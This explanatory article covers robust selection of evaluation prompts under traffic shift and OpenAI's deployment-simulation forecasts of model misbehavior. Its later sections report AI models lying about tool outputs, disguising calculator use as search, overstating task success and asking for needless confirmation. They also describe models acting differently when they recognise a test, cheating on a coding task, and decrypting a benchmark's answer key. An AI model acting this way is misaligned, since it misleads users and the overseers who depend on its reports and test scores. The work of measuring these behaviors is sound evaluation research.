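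| 1 | 30% | 76% | 1.84 | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | 30% | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 53% | 30% or 76% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first lower bound is zero because a test with 76 percent long prompts exactly matches the only traffic on the list. The bounds meet after the third round, and the answer is a test with 53 percent long prompts. This test halves the worst distance but is 0.92 units from today's traffic.

If the bounds differ by less than ε when the algorithm stops, the test that produced the upper bound has a worst case within ε of the best possible. Bouyamourn's 2025 version proves that the bounds enclose the optimum, but its pseudocode returns the evaluator's next choice of test, which has not yet been through the adversary's step. An evaluator should keep the test that produced the upper bound, or run the adversary's step once more on the new test.

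The guarantee also requires exact solutions to both steps. The adversary's step is easy for a single translation, because the only unknown is the distance moved. The evaluator can calculate W1 at distances 0.02 apart and miss the maximum by no more than 0.01. Choosing the prompts is harder, and a pool can contain tens of thousands of them. In the 2025 paper's runtime tests without an adversary, an exact choice of 25 sites from 100 took 19 seconds, and 37 from 150 took more than ten minutes.

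For more than 100 sites, the 2025 version by default solves a relaxed problem in which sites can be partly selected, then rounds the result. When the candidate sites are also the target population and there is no adversary, selecting the same fraction of every site reproduces the population at a distance of zero. This solves the relaxed problem but doesn't show which sites to keep. Evaluators with large pools will probably need an approximate method, such as repeatedly adding the prompt that most reduces the worst-case distance, and they would lose the guarantee.

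Evaluators can also avoid much of the game's compromise by reweighting the scores for long and short prompts to match the traffic. A test with 53 percent long prompts gives a raw score of about 69 percent, which is 9 points too low for today's traffic and 9 points too high for the most tilted traffic. Reweighting removes both errors, and it works even for a mix that nobody foresaw. The robust selection still helps with precision. For traffic with 76 percent long requests, the reweighted score has a standard error of 2.4 points if 265 of the 500 test prompts are long, and 3.1 points if only 150 are.

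### Class sizes in Tennessee and microcredit in Morocco

The Tennessee data come from an experiment in the 1980s that randomly assigned pupils to smaller or regular classes. Schools are the sites, and the researcher wants to estimate the effect of small classes on test scores in a population that differs from the one used for planning. With a shift of 3, Bouyamourn found these biases:

| Selection method | Bias, in test-score points |
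|---|---|
| Robust to the named direction | 2.61 |
| k-median | 8.97 |
| Random | 9.12 |

When the population shifted, the robust method had about 71 percent less bias than k-median. With no shift, k-median was slightly better, as expected, because the robust method had prepared for a change that did not happen. K-median and random selection had similar bias after the shift, so carefully matching the planning data helped very little once the population had moved this far. Nearly all of the robust method's gain came from knowing how the population would change.

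The revised re-analyses, including the one with tilts of 1 and 2 in Morocco, gave the method the true direction of the shift, as Bouyamourn acknowledges, but an evaluator has to guess the direction.

The translation example shows how much harm a bad guess can do. An evaluator expects the traffic to move 2 units in one direction, so they move the test 1 unit that way. The next table compares this test with one that matches today's traffic.

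| What the traffic does | Distance from the adjusted test | Distance from the unadjusted test |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 2 units as expected | 1 | 2 |
| Stays where it is | 1 | 0 |
| Moves 2 units at a right angle | 2.24 | 2 |
| Moves 2 units the opposite way | 3 | 2 |

If the traffic does move 2 units, the adjusted test is closer only if the cosine of the angle between the expected and actual directions is above 0.25. This condition is easy to meet with two or three covariates. But in an embedding with 768 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, so a guess made without evidence would almost never meet it.

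Past traffic can provide some evidence of whether the adjustment will help. The evaluator can subtract the average embedding of last spring's requests from that of this spring's. With 10,000 requests in each sample, the noise in the difference is at most about 0.014 units. If successive differences have a cosine well above 0.25, the traffic has been moving in a consistent enough direction that the adjustment may help.

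The 2025 version re-analyzed the Moroccan data without giving the method a direction. The original trial offered microcredit in villages chosen at random from a group of 162. Bouyamourn drew pools of 20 or 25 villages, generated synthetic effects on household profits, and used each method to select four or five villages. The simulated shift pushed villages' covariates away from their average. The table shows which method won when selecting four villages from 20. "Signal" sets how strongly the covariates determine the effects, and SPS is synthetic purposive sampling, Egami and Lee's method.

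| Size of shift | Winner with signal 0.3 | Reduction in squared error | Winner with signal 0.9 | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SPS | 71.9% | W1, not robust | 43.6% |
| 0.4 | SPS | 48.0% | W1, not robust | 21.8% |
| 0.6 | SPS | 9.0% | W1, not robust | 30.1% |
| 0.9 | SPS | 45.4% | W1, not robust | 34.2% |
| 1.7 | Robust W1 | 39.8% | Robust W1 | 10.1% |
| 3.4 | Robust W1 | 49.9% | Robust W1 | 10.9% |

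Robust selection beat the other methods only when the shift was large. When choosing five villages from 25, a case tested only with the weak signal, it led by 3.5 to 12 percent at shifts of 0.5 or more. When the goal was a profile of effects instead of an average, no method beat the others by even 1 percent.

These results probably overstate the robust method's advantage. The simulation spread the villages outward, and robust selection tends to pick outlying sites, so the shift favored the method even though nobody had specified its direction. Bouyamourn also ran the robust method with several radii, and the table lists only the winner of each comparison. An evaluator who must choose one radius in advance may not get the full advantage.

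### New kinds of task

Tilting multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't add a kind of request that had a probability of zero. Translation can reach new points, but it shifts all of the traffic by the same amount. If a tenth of the company's users start pasting in whole reports and their requests grow by 2,000 words, the average length rises by 200 words and the traffic moves 2 units, as in the email example. But a test whose prompts are all 100 words longer would contain nothing like a pasted report.

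A mixture describes this kind of change better. If a share s of future requests come from a new distribution N and the rest look like today's, then

W1(Q₁, S) ≤ (1 − s) · W1(Q₀, S) + s · W1(N, S).

The evaluator has to write or collect some examples of N, perhaps from a pilot or a competitor's product. Without any, the second distance is unknown, but the overall score can still change only so much because scores lie between 0 and 100 percent. According to OpenAI, multimedia requests, such as creating or analyzing images, reached 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages in 2026. If an evaluator had tested only other requests and found a success rate of 80 percent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 73.8 percent, if every multimedia request fails, to 81.6 percent, if every one succeeds. Calculating this range requires a guess at s, but no Lipschitz constant or embedding.

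### Traffic that changes because the model is better

The multimedia share rose after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. It had been growing since the start of the year, so the release can't explain all of the increase, but people do bring new tasks to a product once it can do them. Anthropic's September 2025 report describes eight months of changes in how people used Claude. These changes coincided with better models, new features and a broader group of users, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

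When deploying a model changes the traffic, the evaluator can't treat Q₁ as a fixed target for comparing models. Suppose the company's new model succeeds on 95 percent of short requests and 75 percent of long ones, compared with 90 and 50 percent for the old model. On today's traffic, where 30 percent of requests are long, the new model scores 89 percent. Users notice that it handles long documents well, and the long share rises to 60 percent. The success rate in deployment is then 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 75, or 83 percent, which is 6 points below the forecast even though the scores for short and long requests were both accurate.

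The forecast also understates how much the new model helps. On the old mix, the new model leads by 11 points (89 percent against 78). On the new mix, it leads by 17 points (83 percent against 66), because the old model would do much worse there. A manager who sees only the overall rate rise from 78 to 83 percent would conclude that the new model had fallen short of the forecast gain of 11 points.

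These users are moving toward the tasks where the new model has improved most, so an adversary is a poor model of their behavior. The evaluator can look for those tasks in the test results and give them more prompts. A staged release gives better evidence. If the company offers the new model to a random 5 percent of users for a month, the difference between their requests and everyone else's shows how the model changes traffic, at least in the short run, though some habits will take longer than a month to form.

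### Choosing the radius

Bouyamourn concedes that nobody can know how much shift to guard against without making assumptions. The 2025 version gives several options for the radius ρ, based on how much the selection changes as ρ increases step by step. It compares the robust selection with the ordinary one by their Jaccard similarity, the number of sites in both divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 75 to 90 percent marks a moderate radius, 50 to 75 percent a high one, and anything lower the maximum.

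With five sites, the moderate level can't occur, because replacing one site cuts the overlap to 4/6, or 67 percent. With 500 prompts, the moderate level means replacing 27 to 71 of them. But prompt pools are full of near-duplicates, and exchanging 100 prompts for close paraphrases would count as a high level of robustness while leaving the test practically unchanged. More importantly, the procedure measures how sensitive the selection is to ρ, which need not be related to how far the traffic will move.

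Past changes are a better guide. If the company plans to replace its test every three months, it can measure how far its traffic moved in each earlier three-month period. A company without logs could start with OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers individual ChatGPT accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably underrepresents technical work. Those 27 months contain eight separate three-month changes. If the next change is drawn at random from the same distribution as those eight, it has a one-in-nine chance of exceeding the largest of them. A major release could easily make that assumption false.

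The evaluator should measure these past changes by topic share or along a named direction. In a high-dimensional embedding, even two samples of the same traffic are far apart, and that distance could hide a real movement of 0.05. A topic share estimated from 10,000 requests has a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

The company can also start from the score it needs and calculate how much change in traffic its decision can tolerate. Suppose the test score is 70 percent, the company needs 60 percent, and it allows 4 points for noise. That leaves 6 points for bias. With L = 0.05, the sum W1(Q₀, S) + η + ρ can be at most 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2. If the test is 0.5 units from today's traffic and the evaluator allows another 0.5 for hidden features, the decision is safe for shifts up to ρ = 0.2. The company can then compare 0.2 with past changes in traffic, which is easier than defending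 one value of ρ as correct. If traffic has often moved 0.3 units in three months, testing monthly makes more sense than using a more robust test.

### When to refresh the test set

A fixed schedule for choosing new prompts is easy to follow, but it will be too slow after a sudden change in traffic and wasteful in a year when traffic barely changes. The evaluator could instead compare each month's requests with the planning data and choose new prompts when the distance between them exceeds the ρ used in the decision. The comparison should always be with the original planning data, not the previous month's requests, because small changes can add up. Twelve monthly steps of 0.05 could take the traffic 0.6 units away, or back to where it started.

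Weekends and tax deadlines are poor reasons to refresh the test prompts, because the traffic will return to normal. A planning sample that covers whole weeks, and if possible a whole year, already includes these changes. A tax-software company might keep a separate set of prompts for April. A new model, tool or group of customers justifies an immediate check. A change in the model or its tools can alter f as well as the traffic, in which case the old prompts also need to be run again.

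Scores on a new set of prompts can't be compared directly with scores on the old set. If the current model scores 78 percent on the old set and 74 percent on the new one on the same day, the 4-point drop comes from the prompts. The company can then compare the next model's score on the new set with 74 percent.

Monitoring the covariates can't reveal a shift in hidden features, so the evaluator should also grade some fresh requests where privacy rules allow it. With a random sample of 100 requests a month, the score has a standard error of up to 5 points, and pooling three months reduces that to about 3. This is enough to detect a ten-point fall within a quarter, but a three-point fall would probably be missed.

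## Replaying recent traffic instead of selecting prompts

A company that can use its own logs may not need to choose prompts by distance. It can draw recent conversations at random and have the new model answer them before release. Such a sample matches recent traffic on average, even on unrecorded features, and the error in the estimated score doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach at OpenAI on models from the GPT-5 series. Its deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, not how often it will succeed. But unlike the studies of shortened benchmarks, the paper compares its forecasts with what later happened in deployment.

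### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior with an automated auditor.
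4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The first step samples messages, so a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. This weighting is right for forecasting failures per reply. To estimate what share of its users get good answers, a company would have to sample users instead.

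The prefixes also contain the old model's earlier replies, so the new model often continues a conversation that another model began. Some messages, such as requests to try again, exist only because the old model failed, and a better model would receive fewer of them in deployment. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts of misbehavior.

The data are about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August 2025 and January 2026, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about what a tool had returned.

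### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common with the next model. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92 percent of the time, while the challenging prompts got it right 54 percent of the time.

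These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were about extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the test predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation gave 20 correct predictions out of 27 and the challenging prompts gave 16.

Across 60 pairs of a misbehavior and a deployment, the correlation between the forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

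The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows some of these rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
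|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, and the actual rate rose. Forecasts were scored by how probable they made the observed counts. Over all 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts (p = 0.66).

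Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories they will be. Still, the simulation predicted several increases, which a forecast of no change can never do.

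Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, without having looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baselines that had both made the simulation look better. In the corrected analysis, the simulation's rate forecasts beat those from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this as a confirmed result.

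### From misbehavior to capability

OpenAI says the technique can be applied to "any deployment-time model property", which would include the success rate. Measuring a success rate would require far fewer requests than measuring a rare behavior. A sample of 2,000 replayed requests is plenty for a success rate, but it will probably contain no examples of a behavior that occurs twice in 100,000 replies.

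Grading would be harder. A grader can often detect a lie about a tool by comparing the reply with the tool's output, but judging a legal answer requires knowing the law. The grader can't rely on the user's next message in the log either, because it was a reaction to the old model's reply.

Comparing a new model's answers with the old model's is a good way to find changes in behavior, but it doesn't show which model is right. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a comparison of this kind for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. Its "mock replay" gives a new model the tool outputs recorded during a real investigation and checks whether it reaches the old model's verdict. If the old model was right 80 percent of the time and the new one is always right, they agree on only 80 percent of cases, so someone still has to decide which model was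 right when they disagree.

Comparisons between two models may carry over to deployment better than estimates of one model's score. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of each change by comparing simulated rates for both models, so a flaw in the simulation that affected both equally would cancel out. A company deciding whether to upgrade can likewise replay the same conversations with the old and new models and have people grade both sets of replies blind.

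### The same prompt under different conditions

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance alone can't explain the miss, even though the forecast was probably based on only about three cases among 200,000 replies. The top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the simulated rate, about 4.4 per 100,000, is still only an eighth of the real rate.

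GPT-5.4's users may have sent different messages from GPT-5.2's, or the simulated environment may have differed from the real product. To separate these two possible sources of error, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic, which they could collect only after release.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own prefixes, against GPT-5.4 in production | Model and source of prompts | Environment error |
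| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Model and environment | Prompt shift |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against GPT-5.4 in production | Model | Full forecast error |

The first two errors multiply to give the third, and they can cancel. If the environment halves the rate of some behavior and the older prompts double it, the forecast is correct.

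With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Prompt shift therefore explains at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

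Environment error belongs in δ, the error bound's allowance for a change in the response function. If Q₀ is the old model's traffic and Q₁ the new model's, then, apart from sampling error,

bias ≤ L · W1(Q₀, Q₁) + δ.

Choosing prompts closer to the deployment traffic reduces only the first term. In these forecasts the largest errors came from the second, so even a perfect selection algorithm would have left them in place. (In percentage points the calculator-hacking miss is tiny, about 0.03. A bound in points is useful for success rates but not for rare failures, where a factor of 21 may decide whether a model is safe to release.)

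The effect of prompt shift may not stay small. The GPT-5.4 data come from the second and third weeks after release, when many users had probably not yet discovered what the new model could do. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden expansion in a model's capabilities.

A company can check for environment error before a release by replaying its current model on that model's own logged conversations and comparing the new replies' scores with those of the logged replies. The prompts and the model are the same, so any gap larger than chance comes from the environment or from changes since the replies were logged. If the replayed replies succeed 70 percent of the time and the logged ones 78 percent, the company should fix the replay before using it to judge a new model.

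A faithful environment is much harder to build for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. So for coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

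A GPT-5.4-based judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, which is about chance. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own agent sessions also produced misbehavior rates close to the real ones.

For a capability test, though, a simulated response has to be correct as well as realistic. If a simulator reports "all tests passed" after a faulty code change, the response may be believable, but the failure would be scored as a success. Running the code in a copy of the original repository avoids this for commands that don't depend on anything outside the copy. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a report on simulated customer-service agents, tools that change stored data return invented responses, so delays, side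 effects and the behavior of the underlying systems remain untested. The simulation still caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before customers saw them.

### Old prompts and recent ones

WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, can be used to test how much it matters that prompts are recent. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers shared their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed the last turn of 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and graded the replies for the same misbehaviors as before.

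| Source of prompts | Average error factor |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | 1.75 |
| WildChat, 2023–2024 | 2.44 |

The models and graders were the same, so the gap is good evidence that closer prompts give better forecasts. But the two sources differ in more than age. WildChat's conversations came from a different website, and its users had agreed to publish them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting. Nobody measured the Wasserstein distance from either source to the later traffic, so the experiment can't show how much error each unit of distance adds.

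Old prompts were still informative. WildChat prompts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for guessing. They also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real rate, even though the models that first answered them had never shown that behavior.

The forecasts were least accurate for the kinds of use that have changed most. In six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, because the mean error over all the misalignment categories was a factor of only 3.6. Still, it makes sense that the forecasts did worse in these categories, since short chats from 2023 contain little that resembles a long task with tools.

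Misbehavior rates can change even within a few weeks. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, but the categories that varied most changed more between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new standing instructions for the model, rather than from users.

Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to protect against seasonal swings, but they now think the most recent data might have been better. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, about six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. A company could take most of its sample from the last few weeks and include a small amount of older data to account for seasonal swings.

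### Tests that a model can recognize

The bound assumes that a model responds to a prompt in the same way during a test and in deployment, but a model that can tell the two apart may respond differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. The traditional tests in the comparison included AIME problems, SWE-bench, and tests for deception.

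| Source of the record | Share classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model. A test prompt can therefore match real traffic perfectly in topic and difficulty and still be recognizable as a test by its format.

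A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs on the alignment tests, in 0.018 percent of real conversations, and never in the capability tests. This is some evidence that test awareness doesn't distort capability scores, though models don't write down everything that influences their answers.

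The effect can be large when a model behaves differently on prompts it classifies as tests. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of the requests it classifies as real and 70 percent of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99 percent of test prompts and 5 percent of real ones as tests, its test score will be about 9 points below its success rate on real requests, even if the requests are otherwise identical.

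It isn't predictable whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured did change the results, and naming the wrong objective shifted them in the opposite direction from naming the right one. A model that guesses the purpose of a test incorrectly may therefore look less safe than it is.

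Newer models may react more strongly to the mere fact that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that used a coding task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. An embedding would place the two versions of the prompt very close together.

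Anthropic's investigators used readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. They found that it had in 43 percent of the model's alignment-audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much or in which direction the behavior changed, so nobody can use the 43 percent to correct a score.

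Recognizing a test can also directly inflate a model's capability score. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. This method would not work in deployment, because users' questions have no encrypted answer key.

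Replay removes most of these cues because the prompts are real, but a faulty environment can bring them back. According to a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspect a test. Such surprises also occur in real use, so a simulation in which every tool works perfectly would be unrealistic too.

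### When an evaluator still has to choose

Grading often limits how many prompts a company can test. If a lawyer needs an hour to check each answer, the company may be able to afford only 50, and a random sample of that size has a standard error of up to 7 points. The benchmark experiments suggest that careful selection can help at such small sizes. The company can stratify its logged requests by topic and expected difficulty.

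Rare tasks are a stronger reason to select prompts. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns the dose of a medicine. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about two of these. To measure the success rate on them with a standard error of 5 points, the company needs up to 100, and it would have to replay about 100,000 requests to get that many. It would do better to search the logs for dosage questions, test 100 of them, and give them a weight of 0.001 in the overall score.

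Even large replays usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prompts most likely to cause failures, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This works only if the old traffic contains such prompts.

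Recent traffic may not include the tasks a new model will receive if people use that model differently. For example, a log of short conversations contains no task that runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

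Replaying agent tasks can introduce unintended selection. Williams and colleagues drew their 120,000 internal coding sessions at random, but only from sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. Sessions that depend on outside services are probably harder to reconstruct and may also be harder for the model.

The analogy with field experiments is close here. If a company can rebuild only 200 environments, it can record the length, programming language and number of tool calls for all its sessions, then choose 200 rebuildable sessions whose distribution of these features is as close as possible to that of all sessions. Unobserved differences between rebuildable sessions and the rest remain in η.

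Outside evaluators usually have no logs. They can replay public conversations, and they could select or reweight these to match the topic shares that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT. But results can depend heavily on the source. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from two sources. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8 percent of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, but in 0.1 percent of those from Zhang's own organization, Transluce. Zhang warns against comparing the models because each had worked on a different, nonrandom set of sessions. Replaying the same sessions with every model would remove that problem, if someone could rebuild the environments.

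Some outside evaluators are now getting access inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining training, evaluations and the internal use of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement to assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception.

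Privacy limits which conversations even the developer can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, and traffic from the API and its coding tool. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with file attachments. A random sample of what remains represents only that part of the traffic. For example, it would miss a law firm's confidential questions about a long contract, both because they are confidential and because the contract would be attached as a file.

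A company can select prompts by Wasserstein distance without permission to replay conversations, as long as it has the covariates of the traffic. If its contracts allow it, the company could have software record the topic, length and language of business requests without storing the text, then pick public or purpose-written prompts with a similar distribution. To find out how much the unrecorded features matter, it could ask a few customers to let it grade answers to a random sample of their real requests.
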